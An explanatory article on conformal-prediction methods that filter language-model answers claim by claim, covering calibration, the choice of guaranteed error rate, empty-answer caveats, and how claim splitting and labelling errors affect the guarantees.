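# Filtering language-model answers claim by claim with statistical guarantees

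## What it means to filter an answer with a statistical guarantee

Claim filtering is a method for removing errors from an answer that a language model has already written. A program breaks the answer into claims, which are parts that a reader could judge correct or incorrect separately, such as a phrase, a sentence or a short factual statement. It gives each claim a score and deletes the claims whose scores are too low. Many fact-checking tools do something similar, but the methods covered here set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses answers whose claims someone has already checked. This gives a proven limit on the error rate. If a user accepts an error level of 10%, on average at least nine filtered answers in ten contain no incorrect claim.

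Suppose someone asks a model who Abraham Lincoln was, and it answers, "Abraham Lincoln, born in Idaho, was the 16th president of the United States." The answer is right about the presidency but wrong about the birthplace, which was Kentucky. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use a similar sentence to explain their method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. A splitter, usually a second call to a language model, separates the answer into a claim about his birthplace and a claim about his office.

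The next step is to score each claim. One common way is to give the model the same request five more times and count how many of the new answers support the claim. If all five mention the presidency and only one mentions Idaho, those claims score 5 and 1. With a threshold of 3, set in advance from the checked answers, the Idaho claim is removed. A merger, again usually a language model, then writes the remaining claims as prose: "Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president of the United States."

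The score estimates whether a claim is correct without looking up where Lincoln was born, so if the model had repeated "Idaho" in all five extra answers, the false claim would have passed. The guarantee limits how often that happens across many questions. It also depends on the merging step neither adding nor dropping a claim, which Mohri and Hashimoto state as an assumption when they work from labels on individual claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects that a language model doing the rewriting can fabricate claims again, and that filtering often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful.

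Mohri and Hashimoto's own examples, produced with OpenAI's GPT-4 at an error level of 20%, illustrate the complaint about unhelpful answers. The filter cut a five-sentence biography of the architect Zelma Wilson to "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." It removed all of a paragraph on a Colombian high jumper, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine. Both outputs count as successes under the guarantee, because Wilson was an American architect and a reply that makes no claims about the high jumper contains no incorrect ones.

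### Two senses of hallucination

People use the word "hallucination" for two kinds of error in a model's output. A claim may be false, as with Lincoln and Idaho, or a given source may not support it. If a model summarizes a news article about a warehouse fire and adds that the fire burned for four hours, that claim is unsupported even if it is true. If the summary repeats a mistake from the article, the claim is false even though the article supports it.

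Filtering methods handle both cases with a reference, the text or body of knowledge against which someone judges each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto allow it to be as broad as all facts accessible through Google or as narrow as the Wikipedia pages related to the question. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) includes work on chest X-rays, where the reference is a radiologist's report on the same image. In the paper's illustration, one machine-written report contains a hallucinated finding of edema (a build-up of fluid) and another contains one of congestion.

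In these guarantees, a claim counts as correct if the chosen reference supports it, even if the claim is false, and as an error if the reference does not support it, even if the claim is true. Readers need to know what the reference was to interpret a figure such as "90% factual".

Either kind of hallucination usually spoils only part of an answer. A biography may include a person's occupation, which is often easy to know, and their date of birth, which may be nearly impossible. When Mohri and Hashimoto prompted GPT-4 to rate its own confidence, they gave the birthdays of non-notable people as an example of claims that are difficult for anyone to know. Their method relies on the model being rightly confident about some parts of an answer and unsure about others.

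Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If an answer contains ten claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the whole answer is free of error only about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Real errors are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. Still, accepting or rejecting whole answers is wasteful, because a system that rejected every answer with a mistake would often discard nine correct claims to remove one wrong one.

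### Conformal prediction and the rank argument

Conformal prediction is older than today's language models. In its usual form, it takes any predictor, however good or bad, and returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. Lee's seminar slides, *Conformal Prediction in LLMs* (2025), describe an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues used LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, on exam questions with four options.

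The procedure needs a calibration set, which here means old questions whose correct options are known. It also needs a number that measures how badly the model did on each of them. Statisticians call this a nonconformity score, and in the multiple-choice case it can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. (It runs in the opposite direction to the claim scores above, which are high when a claim looks sound.)

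Imagine nine old questions with these nonconformity scores, sorted from best to worst:

0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.38, 0.47, 0.61, 0.80

Suppose a tenth question arrives. Its correct option also has a nonconformity score, although nobody knows yet which option is correct. Assume the ten questions are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order with equal probability. Then each is equally likely to have the largest score. The new question therefore has the largest score with probability one in ten, and with probability nine in ten its score is no larger than 0.80, the largest of the nine old scores.

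The program can now build the set by listing every option with a nonconformity score of 0.80 or less, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20. The correct option is on the list whenever its score is 0.80 or less, which happens nine times in ten. The list will hold one option on an easy question and may hold all four on a hard one.

In general, with n old scores and no ties among them and the new one, the new score is at or below the k-th smallest old score with probability k/(n + 1). For an error level alpha, the procedure sets k to (1 − alpha)(n + 1), rounded up. With nine scores, an alpha of 0.1 gives k = 9, the largest old score, as above, and an alpha of 0.2 gives k = 8 and a cut-off of 0.61. An alpha of 0.05 gives k = 10, but there are only nine old scores, so the only safe output is the full list of options. Nine calibration questions are therefore too few for a useful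 guarantee stricter than 10%, and 99 are enough for 1%.

Rounding up makes the procedure slightly cautious. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the standard result that the probability that the set contains the right answer lies between 1 − alpha and 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration questions, this probability exceeds 1 − alpha by at most one percentage point.

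The argument does not assume that the model is accurate or that its probabilities are meaningful. A poor nonconformity score produces lists too long to be useful, but they still contain the right answer as often as promised. The same is true of claim filters. With poor scores, even the random ones that Mohri and Hashimoto include among their baselines, the guarantee still holds, but the filter deletes more good claims.

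The guarantee does require exchangeability, which holds when questions are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It fails if the calibration questions are about famous politicians and users then ask about minor athletes, because a new question is then more likely than any of the calibration questions to be the hardest.

The "nine in ten" is also an average over random draws of both the calibration questions and the new question. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. It may not hold for a particular question or group of questions, and an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold that does worse than promised for as long as someone keeps using it.

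### From sets of answers to vaguer answers

This scheme is hard to apply to free text because nobody can list and score every possible paragraph about Lincoln, as they could the four options in a multiple-choice question. Quach and colleagues instead sample answers one at a time, discard the poor ones and near-duplicates, and stop when the collection is likely enough to contain at least one acceptable answer. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims for the same kind of guarantee, that the set contains at least one correct answer.

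A set of answers may be fine for some uses, but a doctor who receives three X-ray reports, with an assurance that at least one is probably acceptable, still has to work out which one. Mohri and Hashimoto argue that sets of texts are hard to interpret and act on. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme make a similar point in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* and add that "I don't know" amounts to predicting the set of all possible answers.

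Mohri and Hashimoto avoided this problem by returning a single text and leaving the set implicit. Their approach relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They treat an answer as correct exactly when the reference entails it. In their example, the question is where Lincoln was born, and the reference answer is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The answer "Kentucky" is correct because being born on that farm entails being born in Kentucky.

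Each possible reply has a set of statements that entail it, meaning statements that would make it true. The vaguer the reply, the larger this set. Many statements entail "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", one for each farm, street and town in the state, but only a few entail a reply that names the farm. If y is the reply, y* is the reference and E(y) is the set of statements that entail y, then the reply is correct when y* entails y, or equivalently when y* belongs to E(y). In the second form, correctness means that a set contains the truth, and conformal prediction can control the probability of that kind of event.

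If a model mistakenly answers "Idaho" when asked for the birthplace of someone born elsewhere in the United States, the set of statements that entail its answer doesn't include the true birthplace. Weakening the answer to "the United States" adds the true birthplace to the set, and giving no answer makes the set include every statement. Ordinary conformal prediction enlarges a set of candidates until it is likely enough to contain the truth. Here, the program makes the answer less specific until the set of statements that entail it is likely enough to contain the truth, without having to list that set.

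Deleting claims is the most practical way to make a long answer vaguer. A text that makes two claims is correct only if both hold. Deleting one removes a condition, so the set of statements that entail the text can grow but cannot shrink. The rank argument then applies almost unchanged. Each calibration question has one number, the highest score given to any incorrect claim in its answer. The new answer has such a number too, but it is unknown. In the simplest form of the all-correct guarantee, the threshold is the largest of nine calibration numbers and only claims scoring above it are kept, so the probability that any incorrect claim remains is at most one in ten.

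*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes the correspondence differently. It treats the surviving claims themselves as the prediction set, and replaces the condition that the set contains the true label with the condition that the reference supports the claims that were kept. The entailment version has the advantage of explaining why deleting claims should help.

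Deletion is limited when an answer contains only one fact, because the only choices are to keep it or say nothing. Jiang and colleagues therefore rewrite claims that Mohri and Hashimoto would remove. They describe a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so a less specific claim fits more worlds. For example, if a model's most likely answer for the largest city in the United States is Los Angeles, but its confidence is low, it can answer "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer. This is slightly more informative than no answer. Most work on longer answers still uses deletion, which doesn't require finding a suitable weaker wording.

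### Where the approach came from

The idea of selecting parts of an answer under a conformal-style guarantee appeared in 2023, when Quach and colleagues extended their sampling method. Their program split each sampled answer into sentences and kept those whose confidence passed a calibrated threshold. They wanted to pick out sound statements even when no complete answer was good. They tried this on X-ray reports and news summaries, but not on short trivia answers, where there was nothing to split. The output was a pool of sentences, possibly from several answers, shown alongside the full samples.

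The following year, Mohri and Hashimoto based their whole method on filtering. They split one answer into claims smaller than sentences, filtered them, and merged the remaining claims into a text that a user could read directly. They also supplied the entailment argument, which later papers have kept. For example, *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) still presents a factual claim as one that the ground truth entails. The same paper describes an extension for reasoning tasks, where the steps of an argument depend on one another and a filter must track which claims support which.

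## Choosing which error rate to guarantee

A 10% error limit can apply to the share of answers that contain any mistake or to the share of claims that are mistaken. The same model can produce very different filtered answers under the two limits, so anyone building a filter has to choose between them before setting a threshold.

Suppose a filter keeps K claims from an answer, and V of them are incorrect. The user knows K but not V. In the formulas below, P is a probability and E is an average, both over random draws of the calibration set and the new question.

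| Promise | Formula |
|---|---|
| No incorrect claim (the all-correct guarantee) | P(V = 0) ≥ 1 − α |
| At most m incorrect claims | P(V ≤ m) ≥ 1 − α |
| At least a fraction a of the kept claims correct | P((K − V)/K ≥ a) ≥ 1 − α |
| A limited expected share of incorrect claims | E[V/K] ≤ α |
| At least one acceptable answer in a sampled set | P(some answer in the set is acceptable) ≥ 1 − α |

When a filter deletes everything, K and V are both 0, and the usual convention counts the answer as fully correct.

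### No incorrect claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's main result is an all-correct guarantee, meaning that every kept claim is correct with probability at least 1 − alpha. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) states the same guarantee in terms of errors, so that the probability that at least one kept claim is false is at most alpha. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate.

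Quach and colleagues give a similar guarantee for the sentences they select from sampled answers. It covers all the selected sentences together, and the paper describes alpha as the maximum rate of making any false positive selection. The abstract's phrase "each independently correct" means only that the correctness check looks at one sentence at a time. In an X-ray report, for example, the check compares "The heart is mildly enlarged" with the radiologist's findings, regardless of what the next sentence says about the lungs.

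The guarantee also holds when errors are not statistically independent. During calibration, a question counts as a failure if any selected sentence is wrong, so the failure count already reflects any tendency for errors to occur together.

This is a much stronger guarantee than one about each claim separately. If an answer contains ten claims that are each 95% reliable, and their errors are independent, the whole answer is free of error only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To raise that to 90%, each claim would have to be about 99% reliable. If the errors are not independent, 95% reliability per claim could mean that anywhere from 50% to 95% of answers are free of error. The share is 50% if no two errors fall in the same answer, and 95% if the ten claims in an answer are always all right or all wrong.

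The all-correct guarantee does not limit how many errors a bad answer contains. Suppose 100 filtered answers have ten claims each, and ten of the answers contain errors. If each of those ten answers has one wrong claim, 1% of all claims are wrong. If all of their claims are wrong, the figure is 10%. The guarantee does not distinguish between these cases, because 90% of the answers are entirely correct in both.

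### Tolerating a few errors

Sometimes a filter can only reach an all-correct guarantee by deleting most of the text. Cherian and colleagues had this problem with short biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about people on Wikipedia. Their scores distinguished true claims from false ones less well than on medical questions, so the researchers let the filter keep up to three false claims per biography.

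Their method works for any measure of harm that is zero for an empty answer and never rises when the filter removes a claim. The number of false claims meets both conditions. They think tolerating some errors is suitable when mistakes do little harm or are hard to avoid, such as in a request for ten holiday recommendations or a list of approved drugs that might also treat COVID.

A fixed allowance of three errors is much stricter for a forty-claim answer than for a four-claim one. Mohri and Hashimoto instead offer a partial correctness guarantee, under which at least a chosen fraction of the kept claims is correct with probability 1 − alpha. They tried fractions of 70% for biographies, 90% for questions people typed into Google, and 80% for mathematics problems. The filter removed fewer claims than under the all-correct guarantee, but they describe the gains as small.

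Part of the reason may be how this fraction behaves as the threshold rises. Take an answer with four claims:

- a correct claim with a score of 5
- an incorrect claim with a score of 4
- a correct claim with a score of 3
- a correct claim with a score of 2

Suppose an answer contains four claims, and only the one with the second-highest score is incorrect. The full answer is 75% correct. Removing the lowest-scoring claim reduces this to 67%, and removing the next reduces it to 50%. It reaches 100% only when the incorrect claim is also removed. Mohri and Hashimoto accept a threshold for a calibration answer only if the required fraction of claims is also correct at every stricter threshold. If the requirement is 70%, the full answer meets it, but the threshold must still be high enough to remove the incorrect claim, as it would be under the all-correct guarantee.

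### Limiting the expected share of incorrect claims

A user who cares about the overall quality of many claims may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average of V/K. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026), a statistics paper about choosing patients for a treatment, favors this rate for large-scale screening, where the aim is to find a promising group rather than avoid every false selection.

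An all-correct guarantee at 10% also keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10%, because the share of incorrect claims in an answer, V/K, is never more than 1 and is 0 when the answer has no errors. The reverse does not hold. If every answer has ten claims and exactly one is wrong, the false discovery rate is 10% but every answer contains an error. A low false discovery rate does limit very bad answers to some extent. If it is at most 5%, at most one answer in ten can have half or more of its claims wrong.

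The average also gives each answer equal weight, regardless of length. Suppose nine answers each contain a single claim, which is correct, and a tenth contains 91 claims, all wrong. The average share of incorrect claims is 10%, although 91 of the 100 claims are wrong. For anyone who pools claims from many answers into a database, the pooled error rate is worth checking too.

Conformal risk control is the natural tool for this kind of guarantee. It extends conformal prediction from bounding the probability of an error to bounding the average of a loss, a number that measures how bad an outcome is, and guarantees E[loss] ≤ α. If the loss is 1 when an answer contains an incorrect claim and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the probability of an error, so the all-correct guarantee is a special case. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* describes claim filtering in these general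 terms.

Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. The share of incorrect claims can rise, as in the four-claim example, where it goes from 25% to 33% to 50% before falling to 0. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the standard procedure can fail arbitrarily badly on such losses.

Even so, several recent papers control the share of false claims directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) did so for GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, which GPT-4o had split into claims. The procedure starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it only while the average share of false claims on the calibration set, plus a safety margin, stays within the limit. Over 25 random splits of the data, the measured false discovery rate stayed at or below every target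 they tried.

Prinster and colleagues compared the new procedure with two more cautious methods. One replaces each answer's share of false claims with the worst value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. The loss then never rises as the threshold gets stricter, which conformal risk control requires. In the four-claim example, the loss would stay at 50% until the incorrect claim was removed. The other method, Learn Then Test, treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability over calibration sets. The new procedure kept at least as many of the true claims as either alternative, and often far more.

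The theoretical support for that result is weaker than the experimental support. Prinster and colleagues prove a limit of alpha plus an extra term, which is small if the loss changes smoothly with the threshold and if replacing one calibration example barely moves the threshold. The share of false claims in an answer changes abruptly whenever the filter removes a claim, so it does not fit the smoothness condition well.

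Angelopoulos avoids that condition by choosing from a fixed grid of thresholds, but the extra term can be large. With 1,000 calibration questions and 101 possible thresholds, his general bound is alpha plus about 7.5 percentage points. A user who wanted a proven limit of 10% would have to set alpha to about 2.5%.

*IntroConformal* (2026) uses Learn Then Test to filter claims made by models that describe images, and has a similar drawback. It tests each threshold at a 10% error level, but a correction for testing many thresholds raises the limit to 17%. The method therefore guarantees that at least 83% of kept claims are factual on average.

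All these limits concern an expected share, so the share in a particular batch of claims may be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on the actual share of false selections in a batch. The bounds hold for all cut-offs at once, so the guarantee still holds if an analyst compares several cut-offs before choosing one.

### Sets with at least one acceptable answer

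Quach and colleagues' main guarantee is that a sampled set contains at least one acceptable answer. The set can also contain any number of bad answers, so the guarantee does not limit incorrect claims.

Their program can offer both guarantees together, one for the set of answers and one for the selected sentences. Each guarantee has a small probability, delta, of failing because of an unlucky calibration set, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2 × delta. In their experiments, delta was 0.05, so this probability was at least 90%.

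### Empty answers count as correct

Cherian and colleagues formally assume that an empty answer counts as correct, so that a filter can always meet its target by deleting everything. But the promised error rate then also covers questions on which the user received nothing.

Suppose alpha is 0.1 and the filter returns an empty answer to half of all questions. Out of 100 answers, up to ten may contain an error. An empty answer can't contain an error, so up to ten of the 50 non-empty answers, or 20%, may contain one. In general, if a share e of answers is empty, the limit for the rest is alpha divided by 1 − e. The limit is 50% when 80% of answers are empty. When 90% are empty, it reaches 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection for the answers users read.

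Actual error rates can be close to these figures. With 99 calibration questions and no ties, the overall error rate is at most one percentage point below alpha, so if half the answers are empty, between 18% and 20% of the others contain an error.

The false discovery rate has the same weakness, because an empty answer adds a zero to the average. Partial correctness has it too, if empty answers count as fully correct.

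A better guarantee would limit the error rate among non-empty answers, P(V > 0 given K > 0) ≤ α. Angelopoulos proves a guarantee like this for selective classification, in which a model makes one prediction per question and may decline to answer. He shows that accuracy on the answered questions is at least 1 − α minus a correction, which is small if removing one calibration example hardly changes the threshold. His proof requires each example's loss to change at only one threshold. The loss for a filtered answer can change twice as the threshold falls, first when a correct claim appears and again when an incorrect one joins it, so the proof would need to be adapted. Until a filter has such a guarantee, its developers should report the share of empty answers alongside the error level.

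### One calibration set or an average over many

The formulas in the table average over calibration sets, but most users will have only one, and results can vary a good deal from one set to the next. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 labelled questions in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring correctness on the other. Correctness had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, although some of that spread comes from having only 25 test questions each time.

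The true long-run rate of all-correct answers varies with the calibration set, and using a larger set reduces this variation. With 99 calibration questions, a 90% target and no ties, the rate has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across calibration sets and falls below 90% for a little under half of them.

A two-level guarantee deals with this by adding a second probability:

P( P(V = 0, given the calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

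The inner probability is over new questions with the threshold fixed, and the outer one is over calibration sets. With alpha at 0.1 and delta at 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets produce a threshold that keeps at least 90% of future answers free of incorrect claims. The user cannot tell whether their own set is one that fails. Quach and colleagues state both of their guarantees in this form, and *IntroConformal* does the same for the expected share of incorrect claims.

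The stronger guarantee requires a stricter filter. With 99 calibration questions and alpha at 0.1, the ordinary conformal threshold leaves errors in nine calibration answers. The binomial test that Quach and colleagues use, with delta at 0.05, accepts a threshold only if it leaves errors in four or fewer. Both guarantees bound an error rate averaged over questions.

### Which promise suits which use

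The all-correct guarantee suits text that someone will read as a whole and act on without checking, such as advice to a patient about medication. One wrong dose can do harm even if every other statement is correct, and the patient cannot tell which statement to doubt. If the filter often returns nothing, the limit on the error rate should apply only to the non-empty answers.

The false discovery rate is more useful for a list of candidate facts that an expert will check one by one. Each wrong item takes some of the expert's time, so the total time lost depends on how many there are, and a filter that deleted a long list because of one doubtful entry would waste good material. Partial correctness limits how often a list falls below a stated standard, so it suits an expert who can tolerate some errors but would abandon a list that was mostly wrong. Allowing a few errors per answer is easier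 to explain to users and works well when the answers are of similar length.

A set with at least one acceptable answer is useful when recognising a good answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a programmer can run five versions of a function against tests and keep one that passes.

The two-level form is worth using when an organisation labels one small calibration set and then relies on the resulting threshold for months. If it recalibrates often with fresh questions, the errors from lucky and unlucky calibration sets tend to average out, and the average guarantee may be enough.

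The choice of error level also involves a trade-off, because a stricter guarantee removes more of the answer. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, guaranteeing with 90% probability that every remaining claim was correct required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Their method can choose the level separately for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and report the resulting probability to the user. On the medical questions, these probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, which may be high enough for someone preparing questions for a doctor, but not for someone deciding whether to skip a second dose.

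## Splitting answers into claims and labelling them

Every guarantee described so far is based on a count of incorrect claims, so its meaning depends on how a program divides an answer into claims and on who decides whether each one is correct. Neither splitting nor labelling has a standard method, and both produce errors.

### Sentences or short statements

The simplest method splits the answer at the end of each sentence, as Quach and colleagues did. This takes little compute and keeps the original wording. Most later filters use a language model to rewrite the answer as a list of short factual statements. Mohri and Hashimoto prompted GPT-4 to break each answer into "small, independent claims" without adding information.

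Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) illustrate the choice in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic.

| Claims produced from the sentence | Number of claims | Number correct |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 |
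| He was a French mathematician. He was a philosopher and food critic. | 2 | 0 |
| He was a mathematician. He was a philosopher. He was a food critic. He was French. | 4 | 2 |

A filter that works on whole sentences has to delete all of this one or keep both errors. If the sentence is split into four short claims, the filter can keep the two correct ones, provided the scores are good enough. Splitting also lowers the share of incorrect claims from 100% to 50% without changing the sentence, so any limit on that share depends on the splitter. For this reason, Mohri and Hashimoto state their partial correctness guarantee for the list of claims and not for the answer's text, noting that there is no agreed way to split text into claims.

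The all-correct guarantee is less sensitive to how the answer is split. The sentence is true only if all four short claims are true, so the unfiltered answer counts as a failure in every row of the table. But fine splitting could leave a two-claim biography where sentence splitting leaves an empty reply, and both would count as "all correct". The scores of the incorrect claims also set the threshold, so a filter needs to use the same splitter on new answers as on the calibration set.

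The right level of detail for splitting an answer is not obvious. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags could be divided further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". A splitter that produced many such claims would lower the share of false claims without making the answer more accurate.

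Wanner and colleagues measured how much the choice of splitter matters, using biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. Depending on the splitter, the average biography yielded between 20.0 and 42.3 claims that its own sentences supported. The biographies' scores also varied with the splitter on FActScore, a common accuracy measure defined as the percentage of claims supported by a source such as Wikipedia. The splitter that produced the most claims used hand-made examples in which each claim gave one property of a thing or one relation between two things. The examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the wording of the instruction.

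Some of the splitters also repeated information, with each claim adding a detail to the one before. For example, the first claim might be that a man earned a degree, the second that he earned it in mathematics, and the third that he earned it in mathematics in 1948. If his degree was in another subject, the second and third claims are wrong, and the filter has to remove both.

### When splitting changes the meaning

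A claim such as "She moved to Ohio in 1950" is impossible to check without knowing who "she" is. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested filters on answers that models wrote from a reference text, and instructed their splitter to name the subject of every claim instead of using pronouns. Language models can usually write claims that make sense on their own. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found that 397 did. Only one claim misstated the answer, and the splitter had missed three claims.

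Other missing context is harder to notice. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence describes John Smith's support for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense by itself, but a fact-checker might mark it false after finding that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare. By contrast, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped Bush become president doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits the description.

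They therefore measured whether the missing context changed the verdict. A model rewrote each claim with as much context as possible, and an automatic fact-checker searched the web separately for the short and long versions. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. Some of these differences may come from the separate searches rather than the missing context.

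Splitters can also add claims that the answer never made. In tests by Wanner and colleagues, a splitter that relied on grammatical parsing turned "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". The original sentences supported only 86% of that splitter's claims. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four splitters that use language models, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot.

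| Splitter | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the source text | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore added the fewest unsupported claims but missed almost half of the checkable details. DnD covered the most details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text. Claimify did well on both measures, although its developers designed the test and used the same model, GPT-4o, to run the splitters and grade them. Claimify skips sentences that are ambiguous even in context.

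Other work targets particular errors. *DecMetrics* (2025) looks for omissions with a model that estimates whether the extracted claims together support the original text. The splitting prompt in *TriQua* (2026) requires negations to stay attached to the relation they negate, so that "did not win" doesn't become a claim that someone won.

None of these errors invalidates the rank argument behind the guarantee. If the splitter adds a false claim to a calibration answer, the labeller can mark it incorrect like any other, and the threshold accounts for it. The usual drawback is lower retention. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting every claim that its source sentence does not support. With their own splitter, this removed an average of 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography.

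When the splitting step misses a claim, the effect depends on how the system produces its final text. If a merger writes a new answer from the kept claims, the missed claim disappears, whether it was true or false. If the system only crosses out rejected passages in the original, a missed false claim stays in the answer unscored.

### Who decides what is correct

Each claim in the calibration set needs a yes-or-no correctness label. Quach and colleagues call the rule that assigns this label an admission function. They use one rule for whole answers and another for phrases or sentences. They also allow the label to depend on chance, for example on which reference text the rule compares with the answer. Two radiologists may describe the same X-ray differently, so a finding could be labelled correct against one report and incorrect against the other.

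Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee works with any source of yes-or-no verdicts, including experts, crowd workers and automatic fact-checkers. The labeller needs to judge each original claim only once, rather than every shortened answer the filter might produce, as long as merging the remaining claims into an answer neither adds nor drops any. Fifty answers with ten claims each would need 500 labels.

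They labelled their own data, using Google to check the answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They decided against crowd workers because they had found "extensive errors" in the labels from earlier studies. They finished labelling before they ran any experiments, so the results could not influence the labels.

They counted factual and subjective claims as correct, and unverifiable and false claims as incorrect. A remark that an architect's buildings are beautiful therefore counts as correct, while a true story about her childhood that no source records counts as an error. This means the filter doesn't have to delete harmless opinions, but an answer that is "factual" by this standard may contain statements with no evidence.

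Other papers define a correct claim differently. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which deals with answers based on several rounds of document search, labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only supported claims count as correct, so a true but irrelevant claim is an error. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* instead gives each claim a factuality value and counts the claim as correct if that value reaches a fixed cut-off.

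It can also be hard to tell a factual error from a matter of opinion. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 178 peer-review comments that experts had judged incorrect. They marked each comment "factual" if it got a fact about the paper wrong, "judgment" if it made a poor judgement, or "unclear". They disagreed on 38 comments, and for 17 of these one chose "factual" and the other "judgment".

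### How reliable the labellers are

Even experts can mislabel claims. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of fact-checking for long research reports written by AI, tested PhD-level experts on claims from their own fields whose correct labels were already known. The experts labelled only 60.8% of them correctly.

The same study compared its automatic fact-checker with existing labelled datasets. On one of them, Factcheck-Bench, the checker's verdict differed from the label on 36 of 200 claims. The researchers inspected these 36 and attributed 32 to ambiguous claims or probable labelling errors. Because they had built the checker, their judgement is weaker evidence than a second test, in which experts re-judged 30 other disputed claims blind and agreed with the checker on 28.

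*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found ambiguous claims and labelling errors in fact-checking datasets. Its researchers corrected the wrong labels in one new collection, ClearFacts, and put the ambiguous claims in another, GrayFacts. Training annotators carefully can reduce such problems. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people decide which sentences contained a checkable fact. Their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final labelling, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

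Automatic labels are much cheaper. For summaries, a program can count the words that a sentence shares with a human-written summary, though a false sentence may share many of them. Entailment models, which estimate whether one text supports another, suit the task better. Metropolitansky and Larson used one to check whether each of 80 claims followed from its source sentence. Its labels differed from theirs on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another. GPT-4o's labels, produced with a prompt they wrote for the task, differed on five.

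Judging a claim against a long reference is harder. Chen and colleagues had gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and two graduate students label the same 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The researchers concluded that the model was about as good as a single human labeller.

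That may be true, but 73% is a low standard for a guarantee that is supposed to hold at 90%. Without agreed correct labels, the comparison can't give the model's actual error rate. It also doesn't show whether the model tends to accept false claims or reject true ones, which affect the guarantee very differently.

### What wrong labels do to the guarantee

The guarantee limits how often a filtered answer contains a claim that the labeller would mark incorrect. It does not directly limit how often the answer contains a false claim. If a kept claim is false, the labeller would either mark it incorrect or mistakenly pass it. The first case has a probability of at most alpha, so:

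P(some kept claim is false) ≤ α + P(some kept claim is false but has a "correct" label)

If alpha is 0.1 and the labeller has a 6% probability of making a mistake, the guaranteed share of filtered answers with no false claims falls from 90% to 84%. Nobody labels the new answers in practice, so the formula refers to the label each claim would have received.

If a filter keeps six claims, and each has a 1% chance of being a false claim that the labeller would pass, the whole answer has up to a 6% chance of containing at least one such claim.

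Only the labeller's mistakes about kept claims affect this probability, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide. The filter keeps claims with high scores, and a popular misconception may get both a high score and a "correct" label, especially if similar models do the scoring and the labelling. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, gpt-5-nano wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled those claims, although it had a reference text to check the claims against.

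Testing will not reveal the problem if the same labeller also marks the test answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for example, uses a model's labels for both calibration and evaluation. Its filter could appear to meet the target even if the model regularly passed false claims. A more reliable labeller would have to recheck a sample of filtered answers. If it found wrongly passed claims in six of 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 2% to 13%.

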